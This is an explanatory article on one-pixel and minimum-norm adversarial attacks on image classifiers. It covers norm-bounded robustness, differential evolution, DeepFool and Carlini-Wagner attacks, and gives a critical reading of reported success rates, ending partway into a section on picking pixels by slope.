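# Single-pixel and minimal-perturbation attacks on image classifiers, and why robustness to bounded norms can miss them

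## What does it mean for an image classifier to be robust within a norm bound?

Single-pixel and minimal-perturbation attacks make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture very little. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker can sometimes turn a correct label into a wrong one by recolouring one pixel or changing every pixel slightly, although a person would still name the altered picture correctly. Researchers have spent more than ten years training networks to withstand this, and they usually measure progress within a norm bound, which is a limit on the size of the alteration under one chosen measure. A classifier is robust within the bound for a given picture if it keeps its correct answer under every alteration that respects the limit. The choice of measure matters because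 a change that is tiny under one measure can be very large under another.

### Pictures, scores and margins

Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster ways to train robust networks, describes it as having 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives each image as 3,072 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that black is (0, 0, 0) and white is (1, 1, 1). One step on the old scale is then 1/255, about 0.004, and eight steps are 8/255, about 0.031.

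From the 3,072 numbers the network computes one score per class, and the highest score wins. (The raw scores go by the name of logits; a function called softmax turns them into probabilities without changing their order.) An attacker cares about the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which introduces a recent attack on a handful of pixels, writes this margin as

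$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the score of class $j$ for the image $x$, and $y$ is the correct class. If "cat" is right and scores 7 while "dog" comes second with 5, the margin is 2. The attack succeeds exactly when it drives the margin below zero.

An image stored as 3,072 numbers is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the top two scores tie, and an image that crosses it gets a different answer. Some writers also use "boundary" for the edge of the picture, as when *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023) reports odd concentrations of change "at the image boundaries". Calling those outermost rows and columns of pixels the "image border" avoids confusion with the decision boundary.

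*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a machine learning system to make an error. For images, a person must also still give the altered version its original label. Otherwise, replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would count as a successful attack. The perturbation is the value-by-value difference between the altered image and the original.

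### Four measures of size

How big is a perturbation? Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a perturbation $v$ with entries $v_1, \dots, v_n$:

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^n |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. With $p = 2$ it is the l2 norm, the Euclidean length. As $p$ goes to infinity, the largest entry dominates and the formula approaches the l-infinity norm, the size of the largest single change. The fourth measure, l0, counts the entries that changed. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same, but it is usually called one.

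Changes to an image can be counted in colour values or in pixels, and each pixel has three colour values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, treating two pixels as different if any of their three colour values differ. This is the more natural choice for pictures, and phrases like "one-pixel attack" use it. A budget of 20 colour values doesn't correspond to a fixed number of pixels, because it could change one value in each of 20 pixels, or all three values in six pixels with two left over.

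One perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image changes a single pixel from black to white and leaves the other 1,023 unchanged. Another shifts each of the 3,072 colour values by 8/255 without taking any of them below 0 or above 1.

| Measure | One pixel, black to white | Every value shifted by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| l0, in pixels | 1 | 1,024 |
| l0, in colour values | 3 | 3,072 |
| l1 | 3 | 96.4 |
| l2 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
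| l-infinity | 1 | 0.031 |

The single pixel has three entries of size 1, so the sum is 3 and the Euclidean length is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. The shift has 3,072 entries of size 8/255, so the sum is $3072 \times 8/255 \approx 96.4$ and the Euclidean length is $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$.

The two perturbations have almost the same Euclidean norm. Under l-infinity the single-pixel change is about 32 times larger than the uniform shift, and under l1 it is about 32 times smaller. Which change is smaller therefore depends on the norm. The norm and a limit on it together determine which images the attacker may use, and the set of these images is called the norm ball around the original. For l-infinity with a limit of 8/255, the ball is a box where each colour value may independently move up or down by at most 8/255. The uniform shift is at a corner of this box, and the white pixel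 is far outside it.

The word "minimal" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the fewest pixels, as in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), which changes a single pixel with no limit on the size of the change. It can also mean the smallest norm, very often l2 or l-infinity, in which case the perturbation may change every pixel. The two senses agree only when the norm is l0.

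### What the attacker may do

A norm bound is one part of a threat model, a description of the kind of attacker a defence is supposed to withstand. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They insist on one because a claim of robustness can't be tested scientifically without it, since either no experiment could contradict the claim or any experiment could.

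The attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, one particular wrong answer. The attacker's capabilities are the permitted changes. An l-infinity threat model lets the attacker change every value by a limited amount. A few-pixel threat model, such as the one in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, lets the attacker change at most $k$ pixels, but to any valid colour.

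An attacker's knowledge of the classifier can range from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change in each input value. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, which may be the probabilities or just the winning label. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

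They also say that an attack should be judged against what the defence claims. If a defence is claimed to be robust to l2 perturbations up to 1.5, an attack that uses another kind of perturbation is useful but does not break the defence, because it falls outside the claim. By this rule, a one-pixel attack on a network hardened to 8/255 does not refute the network's claimed robustness, though it does show how narrow that claim is. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) makes the general point that successful defences fit one type of perturbation and typically offer no guarantee against others.

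Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are "highly limited" and match real attackers poorly, but they defend them as precise enough to support careful work. They also argue that a network that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, while one that resists those changes may or may not. This seems right, and it makes robustness within a norm bound a reasonable first test but weak evidence of robustness in general.

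### Keeping score

The usual score is robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which presents a public leaderboard of hardened networks, defines it as the fraction of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can check every perturbation in a 3,072-dimensional box. Computing the exact figure for norm balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that nobody knows a fast general method.

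Evaluators run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. If a network gets 90 of 100 images right and the attack breaks 35 of those, the reported robust accuracy is 55%. The true figure is at most 55%, since a better attack might break more images. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is. Gradient masking has the same effect. Some networks have gradients that mislead the attacks relying on them, so the attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. RobustBench guards against this with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, one of them a black-box attack that needs no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break.

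A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer for every image within a stated region around the input. The fraction of images that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues describe a second kind of score, which sets no limit on perturbation size in advance. It is the average or median size, across images, of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. Attacks that search for this smallest perturbation are called minimum-norm attacks.

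### Training against the attack

The standard way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made it practical with a quick one-step attack whose products they fed back into training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then put it in the form that most later work follows:

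$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that makes the loss largest. The trainer then chooses weights, in the outer part, to keep this worst-case loss low on average over images.

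In practice, projected gradient descent solves the inner problem approximately. The attack starts at a random point in the norm ball, moves every colour value one small step in whichever direction raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the ball, and repeats. Training then updates the weights on the resulting images and moves on to the next batch. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8, both on the 0-to-255 scale.

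Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack they ran. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered its accuracy on them. Both of the robust network's scores have since been surpassed. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined the 98 CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench list for 8/255 and found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust of them scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on clean images. Even the most robust network therefore misclassifies about a quarter of the test images when attacked within the bound it was trained for.

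### Why 8/255?

The original argument for using l-infinity was based on rounding. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255. If no value changes by more than the camera or file format would discard, a sensible classifier should not change its answer. They also explained why it might. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If an attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the small changes add up and raise the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs and a shift of 8/255, the increase is 96.4 times the average weight.

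The rounding argument, however, supports a limit of about 1/255, and 8/255 is eight times that. Mądry and colleagues wanted their set of perturbations to capture "perceptual similarity between images". They treated the l-infinity ball as a natural stand-in and used 8 for CIFAR-10 without arguing for that number. Croce and colleagues adopted 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from the existing literature, along with an l2 limit of 0.5, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. *SORA* uses 8/255 on most of its datasets because earlier papers did. Reusing the same limit keeps results from different years comparable, but another shared limit would do that too.

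The bound was meant to represent one of two things, which people often confuse. One is that nobody would notice the change, but the evidence suggests that the change is small rather than invisible. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers picked out altered images more than 80% of the time at 8/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compared perturbations of this size with harmless edits, using a standard score of perceptual difference. The perturbations scored 0.067, close to the 0.074 for a two-pixel crop and resize and well above the 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy.

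The weaker idea is that the picture keeps its true label. Croce and colleagues rely on this idea, and it mostly holds. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people adversarial CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, so human accuracy on the benchmark would also level off near 90%. Images of 32 by 32 pixels contain little detail, and an attack on a hardened network can apparently make some of it look like something else.

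A white dot on a dark photograph is easy to see, but if it hides nothing important, anyone can still name what the photograph shows. If the bound is meant to include changes that preserve the true label, the dot belongs in it as much as a shift of 8/255 at every pixel does. The l-infinity limit excludes the dot only because the change at that one spot is large.

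## How can changing one pixel change a classifier's answer?

One conspicuous dot can be enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Su and colleagues showed this in 2017 (journal version 2019) with an attack that uses only the class probabilities. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had already attacked single pixels in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016), picking them at random and changing them strongly. They called a pixel critical if changing it alone can make the network misclassify the image. They often found one within a few random tries on small images, but had to change a random set of about 50 pixels in high-resolution images.

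Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan acknowledged that this first method could push pixel values outside the expected range. To fix this, they used a greedy local search, which chooses pixels more carefully and so can make weaker changes, though to more pixels. Su and colleagues report that this search changed about 30 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and succeeded on about 98% of images. They limited their own attack to one pixel and measured how often it succeeded.

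### A search by trial and selection

Trying everything is out of the question. Each of the 1,024 pixels can take about 16.8 million colours, which gives some 17 billion altered versions of one small photograph. Gradients would narrow the choice, but a black-box attacker has none. Su and colleagues therefore used differential evolution, an established optimisation method that keeps a population of guesses and improves it by combining them. Each guess, or candidate, is a list of five numbers: the column and row of the pixel, and its red, green and blue values. The search runs like this:

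1. The program draws 400 random candidates. It spreads the positions evenly over the image and draws the colour values from a bell curve centred on 128, the middle of the 0-to-255 scale.
2. It applies each candidate to a fresh copy of the image and reads off the classifier's probabilities. In a targeted attack, a candidate is better the higher it pushes the probability of the chosen wrong class. In the untargeted attack on ImageNet, it is better the lower it pushes the probability of the correct class.
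3. It makes 400 new candidates, each from three randomly chosen members of the population.
4. It compares each new candidate with the old one at the same place in the list and keeps the better of the two.
5. It repeats the last two steps for up to 100 generations. It stops early if the target class passes 50% or, on ImageNet, if the correct class falls below 5%.

In standard differential evolution, the formula for a new candidate is

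$$x_i(g+1) = x_{r_1}(g) + F\,\bigl(x_{r_2}(g) - x_{r_3}(g)\bigr),$$

where $g$ counts generations, $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are three different random members, and $F$ is a scale factor, here 0.5. Suppose the three members are (12, 9, 200, 40, 30), (20, 15, 120, 90, 10) and (16, 11, 180, 50, 50). The second minus the third is (4, 4, −60, 40, −40). Half of that, added to the first, gives (14, 11, 170, 60, 10): a pixel two columns and two rows away, in a somewhat different red. While the population is scattered, the differences are large and the new candidates land far apart. Once it gathers around a weak spot, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer without anyone having to adjust it.

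The paper prints a plus sign inside the bracket where the standard method has a minus sign, which is probably a misprint. With a plus sign and $F = 0.5$, each new candidate would be one member plus the average of two others, so its coordinates would average twice those of the population. On an image 32 pixels wide, the first generation's columns average about 16.5, so the new candidates' columns would average about 33, which is outside the image.

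### What the success rates count

Su and colleagues tested the attack on an all-convolutional network, Network in Network and VGG-16, all common types of network at the time. Their best-known figures come from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Its 300,000 images include rotated, clipped and blurred copies, and some with stray bad pixels. For each network, they attacked 500 images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes separately, and counted an image as successfully attacked if any of the nine attempts worked. They then repeated the experiment on original CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly.

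| Network | Kaggle images, differential evolution | Kaggle images, random search | Original images, differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG-16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The figures for the original images are more informative than those for the Kaggle set, which included images that the networks already got wrong. The paper's wording suggests that the network's own prediction served as the true label. If so, any change of answer counted as a success, including a change from a wrong label to the right one.

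Misclassified images alone can't explain a gap this large, though. The all-convolutional network had an accuracy of 86.94%, so it misclassified about 13 images in 100 before any attack. Even if the attack had succeeded on all 13, it must also have succeeded on about 64% of the rest to reach a success rate of 68.71%. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were more accurate and more confident on the cleaner original images, which would make them harder to fool. They also altered two of the networks slightly between the experiments, so the images weren't the only difference. The most resistant network was VGG-16 on the Kaggle images but the all-convolutional network on the originals.

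The abstract nevertheless leads with the Kaggle result (as 68.36%, slightly different from the figure in the body). A caption also states that one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images", next to success rates of 35.20% and 31.40%. The data support a rate of one in four to one in three for these networks, which is still high for a change to 0.1% of the picture. *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) later reported similar results from a larger sample of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, counting successes only on correctly classified ones. The attack had success rates of 33% against a ResNet, a deep network of a type still in wide use, and 59% against LeNet, a much older and simpler design.

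The random search in the table repeatedly changed a random pixel to a random colour. Differential evolution beat it on every network, by 19 percentage points on the all-convolutional network and by 48 on VGG-16. It is hard to judge how fair the comparison was, because the paper describes 100 random tries per image but also says that both methods had the same budget of 80,000 evaluations. If 100 tries were enough to change the answer for half the images, pixels that could do so must have been very common in the Kaggle set.

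On the CIFAR-10 networks, the successful attacks changed each colour value of the chosen pixel by an average of 123 to 145 steps, which is 15 to 18 times the usual l-infinity limit of 8. They took an average of 12,400 queries for Network in Network, 16,000 for the all-convolutional network and 20,000 for VGG-16.

Su and colleagues also attacked AlexNet, an early deep network, using 150 larger ImageNet images of 227 by 227 pixels. They report success on 16.04%, or about 24 images, after an average of 25,600 queries. With so few images, the success rate is uncertain by roughly six percentage points either way. The winning wrong class had an average probability of only 22.91%. That is enough to rank first among 1,000 classes, but it means the attack left the network with low confidence in its wrong answer.

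### How one pixel reaches the final answer

The early layers of a convolutional image classifier slide a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, over the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. With a 3 by 3 grid, a changed pixel contributes to nine of these sums, so the change reaches a 3 by 3 block of outputs after one layer, a 5 by 5 block after two, and a 7 by 7 block after three. Most networks also shrink the array of outputs along the way, so the affected block covers a growing share of it. After enough layers, changing one pixel can affect nearly all the values the network uses to make its decision.

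Vargas and Su made this spread visible with what they call propagation maps. Each convolution layer applies many different grids of weights, or filters, and each filter produces its own map of outputs, called a feature map. They ran the original and the altered image through a ResNet and compared the feature maps:

$$PM_i = \max_k \left(FM_{i,k} - FM^{\text{adv}}_{i,k}\right)$$

Here $FM_{i,k}$ is the map that filter $k$ produces in layer $i$ for the original image, and $FM^{\text{adv}}_{i,k}$ is the corresponding map for the altered image. At each position, the propagation map shows the largest difference across all filters. In a successful attack, the difference began as a small spot and grew as it passed through the layers. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map, and in places it was nearly as large as the largest value in the original map.

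A one-pixel change must spread through the network to affect the answer, but spreading is not enough to change the label. In some of Vargas and Su's failed attacks, the difference faded before the last layer. In others it spread as strongly as in a successful attack, yet the label stayed the same. One of these changes cut the probability of the correct class from 99% to 52%, while another with a similar map of the spread cut it only from 100% to 99%. Averaged over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks, the maps looked much alike, except that the failed changes tended to lie farther from the centre of the picture. Whether the label changes depends on which class scores the pixel raises or lowers, and on how large the correct class's lead was to begin with.

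Su and colleagues found that changing one pixel often changed a classifier's answer from cat to dog, but hardly ever from cat to automobile. The attack couldn't move some images to any other class, while it could move one picture of a dog to all nine other classes.

A one-pixel attack's success depends partly on the pixel's exact position. Vargas and Su took each successful attack and applied the same colour change to a different pixel. On a pixel chosen at random from the whole image, it worked 4.9% of the time for LeNet and 3.1% for ResNet. On one of the eight neighbouring pixels, it worked 33.1% and 31.3% of the time. Convolution may explain the difference, since 3-by-3 grids centred on two side-by-side pixels share six of their nine positions. Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerability lies in a receptive field (the patch of the image that feeds a given neuron) rather than in a pixel.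 Vulnerability does cluster, but their conclusion goes too far, because moving the colour change by one pixel still made about two thirds of the attacks fail.

### Counting the pixels that matter

Finding one successful change doesn't show how many others exist, and failing to find any doesn't prove there are none. For a small enough network, mathematical analysis can answer more of these questions. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses a software-testing technique that treats an input as an unknown and works out which values would lead to a given result. Its tool, DeepCheck, applies the technique to networks built from rectified linear units. Such a unit passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it behaves like an "if" statement in a program.

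For a particular image, some of these units are on and the others are off. As long as that pattern stays fixed, every class score is a plain weighted sum of the pixels:

$$f_j(x) = b_j + \sum_i C_{j,i}\, x_i$$

Here $b_j$ is a constant and $C_{j,i}$ is the weight of pixel $i$ in the score of class $j$. If pixel $p$ changes by an amount $d$, wrong class $j$ overtakes the correct class $y$ exactly when

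$$(C_{j,p} - C_{y,p})\, d > f_y(x) - f_j(x).$$

Suppose a linear classifier scores the correct class 2 points above a rival, and a grey pixel's value can rise by at most 1. Raising the pixel can change the answer only if its weight for the rival exceeds its weight for the correct class by more than 2. One pixel is therefore enough when the lead is small or the pixel's weight for the rival is much larger than its weight for the correct class.

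DeepCheck passes these conditions to an automatic solver, which searches for a pixel value that is valid, keeps the pattern of units fixed and changes the label. Gopinath and colleagues tested ten images from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They checked all 784 pixels of each image one at a time. For two-pixel attacks, they ranked the pixels by their contribution to the correct label's score and tried all 741 pairs among the top 39.

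| Digit shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels that work alone | 25 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 36 | 1 | 47 | 2 | 3 |
| Pairs that work | 548 | 198 | 48 | 93 | 260 | 463 | 287 | 651 | 111 | 171 |
| Pairs in which neither pixel works alone | 60 | 87 | 10 | 55 | 114 | 100 | 186 | 75 | 36 | 96 |

Every image had at least one pixel that could change the label, but half of the images had three or fewer. These pixels lay on or close to the strokes of the digit. Changing two pixels together gave far more ways to change the label. The image of a 6 had only one vulnerable pixel, but 287 pairs worked, and in 186 of those neither pixel was enough by itself. The effects of the two pixels add in the weighted sum, so together they can change the label even when neither could alone.

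The single-pixel counts are minimums because DeepCheck ignores any attack that switches units on or off, as large changes often do. The counts also come from a very small network with ten units in each hidden layer and no convolutions. Its accuracy was 92%, which is poor for MNIST. The experiment is better evidence of how changing one pixel can change the answer than of how common such pixels are in networks that people use.

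Brute force is another way to count if the attacker limits the colours. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, point out that a pixel has eight possible changes if red, green and blue may each take only two values. A full search of a 224 by 224 image then takes about 401,000 queries. A CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192, fewer than Su and colleagues' attack used on average. This search would miss pixels that change the answer only in an intermediate colour, but as long as the scores behave like plain weighted sums, the most damaging colour is always an extreme one.

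### Larger images and newer networks

Roith and colleagues also repeated the ImageNet experiment with 1,000 random images instead of 150. Differential evolution succeeded on 15.4% of them against AlexNet, close to the original 16.04%, but on only 11.1% against VGG-16 and 7.1% against Inception-v3, which are later networks. The attacks on the later networks were allowed 10,000 queries per image, compared with 40,000 for AlexNet. The smaller budget may explain part of the difference, but probably not a large part, because half of the successful attacks on those two networks needed no more than about 500 queries. Roith and colleagues do not say whether they excluded images that the networks already misclassified.

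They also warn that a changed label isn't always a serious mistake. In one of their examples, altering two pixels changes the label from "cup" to "consommé", but the network had given "cup" a probability of only 27.1% before the change. Many ImageNet classes overlap in this way, and the success rate counts a confusion between similar classes the same as a gross error.

VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are about ten years old, and there is little evidence about newer classifiers. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 studies published between 2017 and February 2026, none of which measured how vision transformers respond to one-pixel attacks. These networks, now widely used, cut an image into patches and process the patches together, which might or might not dilute the effect of one pixel. The review presents this as an open question, but its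 ranking of vulnerable fields assumes that the effect is diluted, because it gives the way transformers spread their attention over an image as one reason natural photographs are less at risk.

Most of the 32 studies in Morshed and colleagues' review used a narrow range of images, chiefly MNIST and CIFAR-10, and only four used a highly diverse set. The review rates 28 of the studies as reproducible, but just two supplied their complete code. Morshed and colleagues decline to rank the attack methods by success rate because the studies used different networks, data and measures. Experiments on ordinary photographs don't support the review's opening claim that one pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification". The attack failed on most correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, except with LeNet. When it worked in Su and colleagues' tests on the original images, the wrong class had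 an average probability of 54% to 60%.

According to the review, one-pixel attacks on a system that looks for dividing cells in breast-cancer slides succeeded 91% of the time, and the system's confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.10. That success rate would be far higher than any in the ImageNet experiments. The slide images measure only 64 by 64 pixels and the system chooses between two classes, so a high rate is not absurd. But the review attributes the result to different papers in different places and gives inconsistent image counts. This second-hand figure shouldn't carry much weight without the original experiment to support it.

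The same goes for the claim that one-pixel attacks fooled a traffic-sign classifier in the physical world, with 25% success at viewing angles of up to 45 degrees. The review supports this claim with a reference number that it uses elsewhere for a measure of image quality. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the review's own judgement that the attack has little practical use outside controlled digital settings.

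### What an attacker needs in practice

Su and colleagues' search needs class probabilities to tell whether a candidate pixel change has moved the image closer to the decision boundary. If a service returns only the winning label, the search can't measure that progress. Random guessing still works in that case, as it did for Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, but it succeeds less often.

The attacker must also be able to send many versions of the same picture. In Roith and colleagues' test on AlexNet, half of the successful attacks took no more than 785 queries. But the attacker can't tell in advance which images will work, and each failed attack uses the maximum number of queries. Including failures, the average was about 34,000 queries per image. A service could make the attack difficult by limiting queries or detecting thousands of nearly identical uploads. Later few-pixel searches need fewer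 queries, and some use gradients instead.

The hardest part of the attack is probably getting the altered pixel to the network intact. In their ImageNet experiment, Su and colleagues converted each picture to a lossless format and resized it to fit AlexNet before changing the pixel, so nothing blurred the change. An outsider usually has to submit the picture before any such processing. If the service halves the width and height by averaging, each new pixel blends four old ones, and the change keeps only a quarter of its strength. JPEG compression discards fine detail and tends to smear an isolated pixel into its surroundings. Even a crop that shifts the picture slightly may break the attack, because it often failed when Vargas and Su moved the altered pixel by one position.

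Morshed and colleagues add that when a camera captures the image, blur, sensor noise and changing light can all disturb a single pixel. They regard the attack mainly as a way to probe a network's fragility. They would keep it as a standard robustness test and, for camera-based systems, add tests against attacks that work in the physical world. A purely digital system, such as a cloud service that analyses medical scans, is a more plausible target. If it accepts files at the network's own resolution and passes them on unaltered, the attacker's pixel reaches the network intact.

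## How do attackers find the smallest change that works?

Su and colleagues fixed the size of the change at one pixel. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that works. If size is measured by Euclidean length, an exact formula gives the smallest perturbation for a linear classifier, and a good approximation exists for a neural network. Minimizing the number of changed pixels is much harder, and researchers have tried half a dozen approaches.

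### The distance to the decision boundary

Take a classifier with two classes and a single score, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, which answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Its decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero. A perturbation $r$ changes the score by $w \cdot r$, so it reaches the boundary when $w \cdot r = -f(x)$. For a given length, a perturbation changes the score most when it points straight along $w$ or straight against it, and the change is then the product of the two lengths. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is therefore

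$$r^* = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|r^*\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs with weights 3 and 4, and its score is 2. The weight vector has length 5, so the boundary, where the score is 0, is 2/5 = 0.4 away in l2 distance, and the smallest l2 perturbation is (−0.24, −0.32). Under l-infinity, the smallest change lowers both inputs by 2/7, or about 0.29. Under l1, it lowers only the input with the larger weight, by 2/4 = 0.5. Only the l1 solution leaves an input unchanged, which is why some few-pixel attacks start from it.

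*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended the formula to neural networks. With several classes, each rival class has its own boundary, and the nearest one may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For example, if a rival trails by 2 points and the difference between its weights and the correct class's has length 5, its boundary is 0.4 away. A rival that trails by 3 points is only 0.3 away if that difference has length 10. DeepFool computes this distance for every rival and moves the image toward the closest boundary.

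A network's boundaries are curved, so one step rarely lands exactly on them. DeepFool uses the gradients at the current image to approximate the network as linear, then moves to the nearest point where this approximation would score two classes equally. It repeats this from the new point until the label changes, much like Newton's method for solving equations. Finally, it lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary.

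Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find the true minimum, but the perturbations it found were short. On a Network in Network classifier trained on CIFAR-10, they averaged 2.3% of the image's Euclidean length. The earliest optimisation method reached 2.4%, but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with about one second for theirs. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues needed 12%, though the comparison is unfair to that attack because it is designed for the l-infinity norm and the experiment used the same step size for every image.

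Carlini and Wagner replaced the sequence of straight steps with a longer optimisation that balances size against success. For a chosen wrong class $t$, their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Bigl(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Bigr).$$

The second term measures how far the target class's score falls short of the highest other score, and it is zero once the target class ranks first. If the constant $c$ is too small, the image stays near the original and the attack fails, while a $c$ that is too large changes the image more than necessary. The attack runs a binary search of 20 rounds, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each, for the smallest $c$ that works. To keep every colour value valid, it writes each one as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(u)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. It then rounds the values to the 256 levels of an image file and, if rounding weakens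 the attack, adjusts them one at a time to restore it.

This extra effort exposed a false result about defensive distillation, a method that trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image. The distilled networks had adversarial examples close to the original images that the earlier attacks had failed to find.

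### What a fixed limit hides

A test at a fixed limit records only whether each image passes or fails. Suppose two networks both score 60% at 8/255, but the surviving images break at 9/255 on the first network and at 20/255 on the second. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation for each image reveals this difference. These distances also give the robust accuracy at every limit, which is the share of images whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than that limit (an image that the network already gets wrong counts as distance zero).

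Accuracy can fall very steeply as the attacker is allowed to change more pixels. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified 20.6% of test images correctly after a combination of strong attacks had changed up to three pixels, but only 0.6% when the limit was eight. Anyone who tested only three-pixel attacks would report a fifth of the images as robust, even though nearly all of them could be misclassified by changing at most five more pixels.

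An average distance can also hide this, because a few very robust images raise it. A weak attack makes the average too high as well, just as it does with robust accuracy.

### Why counting pixels is harder

Projected gradient descent works well in the l-infinity and l2 balls partly because those sets are convex, meaning that the straight line between two allowed perturbations contains only allowed perturbations. The set allowed by a pixel budget isn't convex. If two perturbations each change one pixel, and the pixels are different, the perturbation halfway between them changes both, which exceeds a one-pixel budget. An attack therefore can't move in a straight line from one choice of pixels to another without leaving the allowed set.

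An attacker can't try every set of pixels. There are about $5.5 \times 10^{41}$ ways to pick 20 pixels out of 1,024, even before choosing their new colours. The number of changed pixels also gives no gradient to follow, because it stays the same however much a changed pixel's colour differs from the original, and drops only when the pixel returns to exactly its original colour. In general, finding the fewest pixels to change is NP-hard, as is computing robust accuracy exactly.

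Large changes to a pixel can also make the gradient less reliable. The gradient gives the slope of the margin at the current colour. If the slope is 3, lowering a value by 0.01 should reduce the margin by about 0.03. Lowering it by 1 would reduce the margin by 3 if the slope stayed the same, but the slope may flatten or reverse over that distance. Few-pixel attacks usually need changes of about 1, and the attacker has to choose which few pixels to change before making them.

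### Picking pixels by slope

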